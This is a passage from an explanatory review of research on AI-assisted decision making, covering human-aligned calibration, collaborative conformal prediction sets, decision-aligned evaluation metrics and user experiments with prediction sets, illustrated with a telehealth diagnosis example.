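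Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) give another reason to do this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They assume that if a rational person would treat a patient at given levels of confidence, she would also treat if her own confidence or the model's were higher. They prove that such a person may be unable to make the best decisions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence is informative.

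Suppose the doctor's confidence is low or high, the model's probability is 40% or 60%, and the four combinations are equally common. The table gives the share of patients who have the disease.

| | Model's probability 40% | Model's probability 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence low | 10% | 75% |
| Doctor's confidence high | 70% | 45% |

The columns average 40% and 60%, so the model is calibrated. The disease is also more common when the doctor's confidence is high, at 57.5% compared with 42.5%. But it is less common when the doctor's confidence and the model's prediction are both high than when only one is, perhaps because a harmless look-alike raises both. With the same costs as before, the best policy is to treat when exactly one of them is high, for an average cost of 0.1375 per patient. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as confidence rises can't get the average cost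 below 0.175.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model human-aligned if such reversals do not occur. In symbols, for a model's confidence b and a person's confidence h, alignment within α requires

P(disease | b, h) − P(disease | b′, h′) ≤ α whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

apart from a small share of exceptional cases. The largest violation in the table is 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30. If a model is aligned within α, some rule that treats higher confidence as a stronger reason to act comes close to the best possible utility. With the costs used here, the gap is at most 1.3α.

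They also prove that multicalibration within each level of the person's confidence is enough for alignment. The model in the table would then show 10% or 75% when the doctor's confidence is low, and 70% or 45% when it is high. She could treat whenever the number is above 60%, which is the best policy. Developers would need enough labelled cases at each level of her confidence.

The evidence that alignment helps people is mixed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people in four tasks. People raised their confidence when the model's was higher, whatever they had thought initially. People with the model's help outperformed the model alone only in the best-aligned task, recognising cities from photographs. In a task about dating paintings, people ranked a random pair of cases correctly 72.7% of the time without help and 82.0% with it, while the model alone did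 so 86.7% of the time. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, then ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated model's probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Participants who first guessed the pile's less common colour were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the more common one in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group.

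But changing the cards also changed what participants knew, so the difference may not be due to alignment alone. A fairer test kept the worst-aligned group's way of choosing cards and used multicalibration to change only the model's numbers. The largest violation of alignment fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but people's final choice was the better colour only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong only when their first guess was already the better colour.

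Collina and colleagues propose that the person and the model take turns predicting, each revising after seeing the other's latest prediction. They prove that the final predictions can be as accurate as the best model in a chosen class that uses both parties' data, without either party sharing its own. The proof requires that whenever the combined data is useful, at least one party's data is useful alone, which rules out the example with two traits. Each party must also make predictions that no simple model of its own data could improve, even after taking account of the other's last prediction, and a doctor is unlikely to meet that standard without help.

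### Building the set together

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the same idea to prediction sets. The person proposes a set, and the model removes some labels and adds others. The aim is the smallest average set that meets two conditions:

- When the proposal contains the true label, the final set loses it at most a share ε of the time.
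- When the proposal misses the true label, the final set recovers it at least a share 1 − δ of the time.

If the true probabilities are known, the best set uses one cut-off for labels that the person proposed and another for the rest. The practical version estimates both cut-offs from past cases:

1. Take labelled cases for which the person proposed a set, and subtract the true label's softmax score from 1 in each.
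2. Separate the cases in which the proposal contained the true label from those in which it did not.
3. Find a threshold for each group with the rank rule of split conformal prediction, using coverage of 1 − ε for cases the person got right and 1 − δ for cases she missed.
4. For a new case, keep each proposed label whose score is within the threshold from the cases she got right, and add each other label whose score is within the threshold from the cases she missed.

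The telehealth patient has softmax scores of 0.60 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.05 for C. If the thresholds are 0.90 for labels the doctor proposes and 0.50 for the others, a proposed label needs a softmax score of at least 0.10 and any other label needs at least 0.50. If the doctor proposes {B, C}, the program keeps B, drops C and adds A, so the final set is {A, B}.

Both conditions hold on average if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, including in how the doctor proposes sets. She may change her habits as she gets used to the model, for example by proposing shorter sets. An online version therefore adjusts the relevant threshold after each outcome. With a step size of 0.05 and ε = 5%, it raises the threshold for proposed labels by 0.0475 after losing a correct label and lowers it by 0.0025 after keeping a correct label. After 1,000 cases in which the doctor's set included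 the correct label, the share of those labels lost is within about 2 percentage points of the 5% target, however the cases or her habits have changed. But this version needs the true diagnosis after each decision, which is often impossible to get in medicine.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on distorted photographs with 16 possible labels and on medical diagnosis with two language models, GPT-5 and the weaker GPT-4o. Each cell gives coverage and average set size.

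| Task | Proposed sets | Model alone | Joint sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, one label proposed | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.48 | 88%, 1.36 |
| Photographs, two labels proposed | 80%, 2.00 | 91%, 1.65 | 90%, 1.49 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.76 | 91%, 1.59 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label proposed | 71%, 1.00 | 88%, 4.64 | 90%, 2.84 |

The joint sets were smaller than the model's own sets at similar coverage, and the proposals helped most when the model was weak. However, no doctors took part. The photograph proposals were the most popular answers from several people, and the diagnoses came from a list that a rule-based program generated for synthetic patients. The results show that the algorithm can use a second source of information. They don't show whether doctors would supply useful information or make better decisions with the smaller sets.

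### Finding information that goes unused

Before asking doctors for estimates or sets, a hospital would want to know whether the doctors' judgement adds anything. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) examines whether experts add value that no algorithm using the available data could capture. A doctor can be less accurate than the model overall and still have information the model lacks, so comparing their accuracy doesn't answer this question.

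*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine et al., 2024) examines 2,893 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The researchers sorted them into 669 groups, within which every patient had the same values for the nine inputs to a standard risk score. No algorithm limited to those inputs can distinguish patients within a group, but physicians' decisions to hospitalise gave some indication of which of these patients would suffer an adverse event.

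Most of the groups contained only a handful of patients, so Alur and colleagues also compared patients with the same overall score. The decisions were still informative at most scores, including those just above and below the recommended cut-off for hospitalisation. They were also informative within seven larger groups, chosen so that no shallow decision tree could usefully separate the patients in each group. However, admission can itself affect whether an adverse event happens or whether anyone records it, which complicates these findings.

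Guo and colleagues put a value on unused information, developing an approach from *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They assume that any information a person uses will eventually show up as variation in her decisions. The unused value of a signal V is then

best expected payoff given both the decisions and V − best expected payoff given the decisions alone

If the doctor in the first example treats everyone, the sign has an unused value of 0.18 − 0.105 = 0.075. If she treats only patients with the sign, the sign's unused value is zero. The model's constant 70% has no value in either case.

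The measure can distinguish models that are about equally accurate. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, while the other used only features that people understood. The models' average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5%, but the one with the disguised features had more unused value. It reduced people's errors only slightly more than the other model did, by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0.

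Highlighting the features that gave the model information people lacked made more difference. With the more complementary model, explanations with these highlights brought a reduction of 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary explanations. With the other model, the reduction with highlights was only 5.3 points. The researchers designed the task to give people and the model different information, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary work.

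They also applied the measure to chest X-rays, using blood tests as the outcome. For all five models, the radiologists' reports and the model's predictions each added information to the other. It may therefore be a mistake to discard the doctor's judgement even where a model is the better predictor.

### When the doctor knows nothing extra

Psychologists have long studied the opposite case. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence informally, with statistical prediction, which applies a rule based on past frequencies. He concluded that the rule would generally do at least as well as the expert if both had the same data and there were only a few possible outcomes.

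Recht reviews the evidence since then in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). In 2000, Grove and colleagues analysed 136 comparisons of mechanical rules with expert judgement. The rules were better by at least about 5 percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were close in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in less than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 48 comparisons in 2006, with 52% favouring statistical methods and 10% favouring experts.

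Recht argues that the result is true almost by definition when people judge predictions by their average score. For patients with identical data, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and under the Brier score it equals that frequency. An expert who has no other information and gives these patients different predictions can only do worse on average.

Meehl gave a famous example of this objection. According to a table, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. Meehl replied that we should check the record of experts who claim to recognise such exceptions, as we would any other predictor's.

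The telehealth doctor's sign may be useful information that the model lacks, or it may be worthless. Suppose the disease is equally common with and without the sign. If she still treats only patients who have it, her average cost is 0.23, compared with 0.18 for treating everyone. Relying on the sign therefore raises her average cost by 0.05 if it is worthless, but lowers it by 0.075 if it is as informative as she believes.

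So the clinical-versus-statistical research does not contradict the findings from emergency medicine. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) reports that people did not outperform algorithms on average but were more accurate on some kinds of cases that the researchers could identify in advance. However, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of clinical studies, found that clinicians working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, although it describes the evidence as preliminary.

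Recht also describes limits to the case for rules. Rules lose accuracy as populations change, and some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. Practitioners who defer to rules too often may lose their own expertise. An average score may also leave out benefits that matter to the individual patient. However, language models can now read detailed health records, so some information that used to be private is now available to a model.

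When the doctor has no extra information, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions. For liability reasons, a clinic may still require a doctor to decide. The display's purpose is then to give her good reasons to rely on the model. She needs calibrated probabilities and evidence that she doesn't make better decisions by overriding the model.

The clinic could collect that evidence by recording each time she overrides the model and what the patient turned out to have. Given how this example weighs unnecessary treatment against untreated disease, leaving patients untreated against the model's advice is justified if fewer than 60% of them have the disease. A rate of 45% would therefore support her judgement, and a rate of 70% would be a reason to follow the model.

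## Do the usual test scores show which method leads to better decisions?

A clinic can learn from its own records whether its doctor should override a model, but only after choosing the model. Developers usually compare models before then, using test scores they calculate on held-out cases without involving a doctor. Researchers also use these scores to argue that their new ways of quantifying uncertainty are an improvement.

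### Five common scores

| Score | Calculation | What it can score |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened | Probabilities |
| Brier score | Average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0) | Probabilities |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between predicted and observed frequencies | Probabilities |
| Coverage | Share of cases in which the output contains the truth | Sets and ranges |
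| Average set size | Average number of labels in the set, or length of the range | Sets and ranges |

The telehealth patient has a 35% probability of condition B. If the patient turns out to have B, this prediction has a log loss of 1.05 and a Brier score of 0.42. If not, the figures are 0.43 and 0.12. The Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome never exceeds 1, but log loss has no upper limit. It becomes infinite if even a single prediction gives a probability of 0 to something that then happens.

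For a yes-or-no outcome, expected calibration error groups predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with how often the event happened there. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) point out in *U-Calibration* that without bins, a tiny change to each prediction can greatly increase the error. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients exactly a 50% chance of having a disease, and half of them have it. The error is 0. If the developers add a tiny random amount to each prediction, every patient forms a separate group with an outcome of 0 or 1, and the error jumps to about 0.5. Bins prevent this, but the result then depends on where their edges are.

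None of the five scores works for every kind of output. Log loss requires probabilities, so it can't score a set such as {A, B}, or the word "probably" until someone assigns it a number. Evaluating a model that sometimes makes no prediction also requires its answer rate and the error rate among its answers.

### A score as an average over many decisions

Log loss and the Brier score are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 35% chance and reports r expects a Brier score of 0.35(1 − r)² + 0.65r², which is lowest at r = 0.35. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.35(1 − r) + 0.65r, and the forecaster would do best by reporting 0. Calibration error doesn't reliably favor honest forecasts either, because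 a forecaster can also bring it to zero by giving everyone the base rate.

For a yes-or-no outcome, a proper score is also an average of the losses that people who weigh the two kinds of error differently would suffer if they acted on the prediction. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from leaving a sick one untreated, scaled so that the two add up to 1. A person who trusts the predicted probability p that the patient is sick should treat when p is above c. In the choice between a cream and a referral, an unnecessary referral loses 20 points and a missed case of B loses 90, so c is 20/110, the 18% threshold from before.

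The score is then

score = ∫ (loss at cost c) × w(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

where w(c) is the weight on people with that cost. Suppose again that the probability is 0.35 and the patient has B. Everyone with a threshold of 0.35 or more leaves the patient untreated and loses 1 − c. With a constant weight of 2, these losses add up to (1 − 0.35)² = 0.42, which is the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), they add up to −ln 0.35 = 1.05, which is the log loss. Accuracy fits the same formula if all the weight is at c = 0.5, where both errors are equally bad.

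These weights explain why scores can rank the same systems differently. In the earlier example of two perfectly calibrated systems for detecting cancerous blood cells, system A gives a third of the cells a 0% or 100% chance of being cancerous and the rest a 50% chance, while system B gives every cell a chance of about 21% or 79%.

| Score | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.46 | 0.52 | A |
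| Brier score | 0.167 | 0.167 | Equal |
| Accuracy | 67% | 79% | B |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | Equal |

System A leads to better decisions for anyone with a threshold below 32% or above 68%, and system B does for everyone in between. A scores better on log loss, which gives extra weight to extreme thresholds, and B scores better on accuracy, which depends only on the 50% threshold. They tie on the Brier score, which weights all thresholds equally. A doctor who knows her threshold doesn't need any of these scores, because she can calculate each system's loss at that threshold.

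The extra weight at the extremes can also reward improvements that would change few people's decisions. If a patient has the disease, a model that gave it a 1% probability has a log loss 2.3 lower than one that gave it 0.1%. All of that difference comes from people with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The doctor with an 18% threshold would leave the patient untreated either way.

### Choosing the weights openly

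In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test for scores. They call a score decision-aligned with a family of decisions if those decisions can be weighted so that the score ranks any two lists of predictions exactly as their average utility would, including ties. Log loss, the Brier score and accuracy pass this test for yes-or-no decisions, but calibration error fails it under any weighting.

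Calibration error fails to show which method leads to better decisions because it pools cases. The doctor's total utility is a sum over patients, so the effect of changing one patient's prediction doesn't depend on the others, but the effect on calibration error depends on who else is in the bin. Suppose a bin runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and holds two patients, of whom only the first has the disease, so the disease rate is 0.50. The model changes the first patient's probability from 0.45 to 0.55, which can only help a doctor who trusts it. If the second patient's probability is 0.45, the bin's average rises from 0.45 to 0.50 and the calibration error falls from 0.05 to 0. If the second patient's probability is 0.55, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and the error increases from 0 to 0.05.

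Proper scores also fit some other decisions poorly. When a lender can fund only a few of many applicants, the outcome depends on which applicants rank highest, but log loss and the Brier score also respond to predictions for applicants with no chance of being chosen. When a user can either accept a numerical forecast or decline it for a fixed penalty, log loss matches a weighting of such decisions only if very small penalties and variances are excluded. Most of the weight then falls on cases where declining carries almost no penalty.

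Schneider and colleagues propose prior-weighted utility metrics. The evaluator chooses and states the family of decisions and the weights. For yes-or-no decisions, their default weighting is a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.1, where a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares the weights at several thresholds.

| Threshold c | Log loss | Brier score | Beta(2, 10) |
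|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 0.18 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 0.90 | 11.1 | 2 | almost 0 |

They call the weights behind the usual scores "pathological". That is fair for log loss if hardly anyone has a threshold near 0 or 1, but it seems harsh for the Brier score, whose equal weights are a natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the users. Their own default puts only 0.6% of its weight on thresholds above 50%, so it suits screening for disease but not spam filtering, where losing a real message is usually worse than letting spam through.

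### Ten models and three case studies

To test whether the choice of score matters in practice, Schneider and colleagues trained ten classification models and ten regression models on five datasets each. They ranked the models by each score and by the utility gained from their predictions, then measured agreement with Kendall's tau. This is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.8 therefore means that 90% of pairs agree, not 80% as stated in the paper. The table gives the lowest and highest of the five datasets' median tau values.

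| Decision | Log loss | Calibration error | New metric for that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.16 to 0.61 | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Pick a few cases, yes-or-no outcome | −0.24 to 0.55 | −0.29 to 0.43 | −0.11 to 1.00 |
| Predict a number or abstain | −0.48 to 0.81 | −0.08 to 0.44 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Pick a few cases, numerical outcome | −0.18 to 0.72 | −0.53 to 0.34 | 0.81 to 0.96 |

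The new metrics had an advantage here because the researchers drew the test decisions from the same weightings that define the metrics. Even so, log loss did well on yes-or-no decisions, and in a smaller test with more than two classes, the Brier score did about as well as the new metric. The usual scores do much worse when the decision is whether to abstain or which few cases to pick, and the choice of score clearly matters there.

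The researchers also moved the peak of the distribution of the test decisions' thresholds from 10% to 20%, 50% and 90% without changing the metric. The metric's agreement with utility weakened but remained among the highest. This suggests that the weights don't have to match the decisions exactly, although the result may also reflect that some models are better than others at nearly every threshold.

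The three case studies are a harder test because their payoffs come from outside the framework. In the first, a Belgian wind farm offers electricity a day ahead and may pay a penalty if it produces more or less than it offered. The operator makes an offer only when the forecast is certain enough. Schneider and colleagues trained ten models on data from June to November 2024, calculated the profit the operator would have made with each in December, and resampled the days of that month 100 times.

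| Score | Median rank correlation with profit | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| One new metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Another new metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The paper describes the new metrics as having the "strongest and most stable positive" agreement with profit. Their medians are the highest, but both ranges include zero. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a correlation of 0.16 means the metric put about 26 of them in the right order, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. One month at one wind farm can't show that the new metrics work for this decision, but it does give a reason to doubt the usual scores. A buyer who chose a model by log loss or calibration error would have had no evidence that this made them more money.

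The other two cases concern credit. In one, a bank approves or refuses applications, and a default costs it 75% of the credit line. The new metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's payoff over two datasets, although its weights matched the costs poorly in one dataset. In the other case, an investor lends 15,000 to the borrowers with the best predicted chances of repaying. The new metric for picking a few cases came second, so the paper's claim that its metrics consistently outperform the usual ones is too strong. The results better support the conclusion that evaluators should state which decisions and costs a score represents. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting metrics for at least two kinds of decision alongside the usual scores.

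### Limits that hold for every decision

Calibration error can't rank models by utility, but it can put an upper limit on how much a person loses by taking predictions literally. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because the corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

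Other people do lose by taking the forecasts literally. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.7 for getting wet, so a person should carry one when the chance of rain is above 30%. Someone who trusts the forecasts always carries an umbrella, for an average loss of 0.15 a day. Someone who knew how often it actually rains after a "40%" forecast would leave the umbrella at home on those days and reduce the average loss to 0.10. The forecasts are therefore worth 0.05 a day to an ideal user, but a user who takes them literally gets none of that value.

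Hu and Wu define calibration decision loss as the largest such gap over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. If CDL is this loss and ECE the expected calibration error, they prove that for yes-or-no outcomes

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

An error of 0.2 thus puts the largest loss between 0.04 and 0.40. A very small calibration error guarantees that nobody loses much, but with a moderate one the largest loss could be small or substantial. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) describes the largest loss as a worst case over all bounded proper scoring rules. The two descriptions match because every decision by a trusting user defines such a rule. A small largest loss also limits what *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls swap regret, the amount people could have gained by consistently replacing one of their actions with another, such as leaving the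 umbrella at home whenever the forecast told them to take it.

Forecasters who learn day by day can reduce this loss faster than they can reduce calibration error. Hu and Wu's algorithm guarantees an upper limit on the loss whatever the weather, and halving that limit takes roughly four times as many days. The best known methods for calibration error need nearly eight times as many days to halve their limit.

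Kleinberg and colleagues use a lower standard. Their U-calibration error is the most that a trusting user could have gained, under any bounded scoring rule, if the forecaster had predicted the base rate every day. It is zero in the umbrella example because, with a base rate of 50%, the person with a 30% threshold would still carry an umbrella every day, and no other threshold makes the forecasts worse than the base rate. A U-calibration error of zero means that users do at least as well by following the forecasts as by ignoring them, though they may not get the full benefit of the information in the forecasts.

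Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that U-calibration error is at most a small constant times the calibration error, and that a good Brier score does not give the same assurance to every user. A clinic can use U-calibration error and calibration decision loss to detect when trusting a model would lead to worse decisions. But both are zero for a model that gives everyone the base rate, so they don't measure how informative a model's predictions are.

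### Coverage and set size

Papers on prediction sets usually report coverage and average size, treating high coverage and small sets as good. There is no general rule for how much coverage to give up for a smaller set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, show how the answer depends on the person by simulating two users. One is an expert who recognises the right label whenever it is in the set, and the other picks a label from the set at random. The expert's accuracy equals the coverage. The guesser's chance of being right is 1 divided by the size of the set if the set contains the right label, and zero otherwise.

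For the three types of telehealth patient and the two cut-offs from before, the two users prefer different sets.

| Cut-off | Coverage | Average set size | Expert's accuracy | Guesser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93% | 1.67 | 93% | 62% |
| 0.40 | 70% | 1.00 | 70% | 70% |

The expert should get the larger sets and the guesser the smaller ones. The available actions also matter, as they did for the value of these sets to an ideal doctor.

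Ding and colleagues studied this conflict in plant identification, where an app shows amateurs a short list of species to compare with their photograph. Their data covers 1,081 species, most of them rare. The table gives results for a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 1.57 | 421 |
| Separate threshold for each species | 780 | 0 |
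| Adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |

The ordinary method looks best on average coverage and list size, but for more than a third of the species it usually leaves out the right answer. Those species include many that botanists most want to find. Setting a separate threshold for each species solves that problem for an expert willing to check a list of any length, but someone guessing from a list of 780 species would be right about once in 800 attempts. The adjusted method divides each softmax score by the frequency of the species before choosing the threshold, which makes rare species more likely to be listed. In the simulations, it did well for experts, guessers and mixtures of the two, and its results varied less between species than those of the ordinary method.

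No people took part in these simulations, and the simulated expert never gets tired. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a longer list takes more effort to search, even for someone who would recognise the right species. If that effort counts, average set size matters to experts too, but how much it matters depends on how long each extra label takes to check.

### No honest score for epistemic uncertainty

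Developers would like a score that rewards ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and evidential networks for faithfully representing the uncertainty in their probability estimates. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no score can do this by comparing predictions with outcomes, as the usual scores do.

The argument for scores that would make honesty the uniquely best policy is short. Take the two ensembles from before, one whose five models all give a 50% probability of disease and one whose models give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Treat each as a belief about the true probability. The average is 50% in both cases, so under either belief any report has the same expected score:

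0.5 × (score if the patient is ill) + 0.5 × (score if the patient is healthy)

A score that rewards honest reporting would have to give someone with the first belief a better expected result for reporting "all 50%" than for reporting the spread, and someone with the second belief the opposite. No score can do both, because the outcome gives information about the average probability but not about the spread around it, so each report has the same expected score under either belief.

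Developers can still use the Brier score of the average, which neither penalises nor rewards an honest report of the spread. Many training methods for evidential networks add a penalty that favours a wide spread. According to Bengs and colleagues, the network reports too little uncertainty if this penalty is too weak and too much if it is too strong. They conclude that a model can't learn this kind of uncertainty from outcomes alone and needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty it reports.

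Repeated outcomes for the same case would help distinguish a probability known to be 50% from a belief spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the true probability is exactly 50%, two independent trials both succeed 25% of the time, whereas under the spread-out belief the expected rate is 33%. This test works for a coin or a machine that someone can run twice, but not for a diagnosis, because each patient provides only one outcome.

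So a test score can't confirm that an ensemble's disagreement is the right size, even though log loss can compare two sets of probabilities. Developers can still test whether the disagreement helps with a task, such as deciding which predictions to withhold. Schneider and colleagues leave predictions of this kind out of their framework, partly because there is no accepted way to evaluate them. They add that models usually average over their internal uncertainty before anyone makes a decision, so the quality of the average affects the result most directly.

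### The user that the scores assume

All the links between scores and decisions in this section depend on the user following a fixed rule. Kleinberg and colleagues, Hu and Wu, and Schneider and colleagues assume the user believes the stated probability and takes the best action under it. Ding and colleagues assume the user either always recognises the right label or always guesses.

A real doctor may do neither. Suppose she treats anything below 50% as "probably not B" and prescribes the cream. For a patient who has B, a new model raises the probability of B from 10% to 35%, which lowers the log loss from 2.30 to 1.05. A doctor who followed the 18% threshold would now refer the patient, but this one still prescribes the cream, so the better score makes no difference to her patient.

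## What happened when people were given prediction sets?

Experiments can test real people instead of these assumed users. In most experiments on prediction sets, members of the public looked at a picture or sentence online and chose one label for it, and every correct answer was worth the same. Under these conditions, the telehealth doctor would have to name the condition and could not refer the patient.

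In an early comparison from 2022, Babbar and colleagues found that people trusted prediction sets more than single predictions and thought them more useful. With only 15 people per group, the study was too small to detect a difference in accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team picked the images by hand, which breaks the exchangeability that the coverage guarantee requires.

### Conformal sets against a fixed list of three

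Cresswell and colleagues ran a larger randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects photographed from awkward angles, emotions in Reddit comments, or the kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. The photographs appeared for 0.22 seconds to make the task harder. After 20 practice items, each person answered 50 or 100 test items, saw the correct answer after each one, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

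For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers measured how often the top three labels omitted the correct label on calibration cases, then used that rate as the target error rate for the conformal sets. The top-three lists and the conformal sets therefore had similar coverage, but the conformal sets were smaller on average and grew when the model was less certain.

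| Task | Possible labels | Stated coverage | Average size of conformal set | Effect of sets compared with no help | Effect of sets compared with top three | Accuracy of model's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 94% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 10 | 92% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67.2% |
| Names | 20 | 98% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1% |

Each effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. For emotions, the effect of 0.4 corresponds to a rise from 55.4% correct with the fixed list to 59.1% with conformal sets. All the effects in the table were statistically significant. Compared with no help, the fixed list also improved accuracy on emotions and names, but its effect on objects, 0.3, was not significant.

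The sets did not consistently save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster only at classifying names, and people without help were the fastest at classifying emotions.

Much of the gain in accuracy seems to come from sets with a single label. In a follow-up test, the researchers used the same emotion model but a less refined method that produced longer sets, averaging 2.77 labels. People's accuracy fell to 56.9%. They did about as well as before with sets of any given size, but fewer sets had only one label. Another follow-up used a weaker model, with 61.1% accuracy, for the object task. Conformal sets were much more helpful with the stronger model, but people given the fixed list of three labels did barely better with it. The researchers had not planned these tests in advance, so the findings are more tentative than the main results.

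Participants could answer outside the set but rarely did. They chose a label from the conformal set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage. That match doesn't mean they knew which sets to reject, because someone could reject 8% of the emotion sets and be wrong every time.

The model alone did better than people who saw its conformal sets on two of the three tasks. On emotions, its first choice was right 67.2% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than those people. People did better than the model on objects, even without help.

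This comparison is unfavourable to the sets partly because the researchers withheld the softmax scores and the order of the labels. For one comment, the screen showed a 92% probability that the answer was admiration, approval or optimism, without indicating which of the three the model ranked highest. Participants therefore couldn't copy the model's top label when a set had several. The trial is good evidence that conformal sets are more helpful than a fixed list when people see no scores. It did not test whether they are more helpful than a single best guess or a list of probabilities.

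### A thousand labels and damaged photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared sets with displays that included scores. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 labels. Participants saw either no prediction, the model's top label with its softmax score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a conformal set with a coverage target of 95%. The set listed labels from most to least likely, without scores.

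Twelve of the 16 photographs were out-of-distribution, with severe blur or artificial snow or frost. Half of the photographs were easy for the model and half were hard. People were right 41% of the time with no prediction, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with the prediction set.

Based on the model's accuracy on each group of photographs, its top label alone would have been right about 57% of the time. All three displays therefore helped people outperform the model, which the sets for emotions and names did not. When the top label was obviously wrong, participants who saw only that label often searched for a better one.

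The results varied widely between photographs, which the overall averages don't show. On easy corrupted photographs, people were right 90% of the time with the top label, 86% with the top ten and 80% with the set, even though every display contained the right answer. The extra labels in the sets seem to have misled or tired people who would have done better to accept the first one.

Sets did better on hard photographs. When these photographs were uncorrupted and the sets were relatively short, averaging 8 labels, accuracy was 74% with sets, 65% with the top ten labels and 56% with the top label, although the 95% intervals overlapped. The table gives the results for hard corrupted photographs, grouped by the size of the conformal set.

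| Display | Contained the truth, shorter sets | People's accuracy, shorter sets | Contained the truth, longer sets | People's accuracy, longer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 24% | – | 52% |
| Top label | 0% | 17% | 10% | 41% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36% | 20% | 30% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45% | 90% | 51% |

The shorter sets here averaged 30 labels and the longer ones 91. Compared with seeing no prediction, seeing the set nearly doubled people's accuracy on photographs with shorter sets but made almost no difference on those with longer sets. The other two displays made people much less accurate on the photographs with longer sets. The ten labels included the correct one for only a fifth of these photographs, and many people seem to have picked one of the ten anyway.

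The paper's introduction describes prediction sets of any size as improving accuracy on corrupted images, while its abstract emphasises small sets. On hard images, the introduction's description fits a comparison with the top label or top ten labels, and the abstract's fits a comparison with no prediction.

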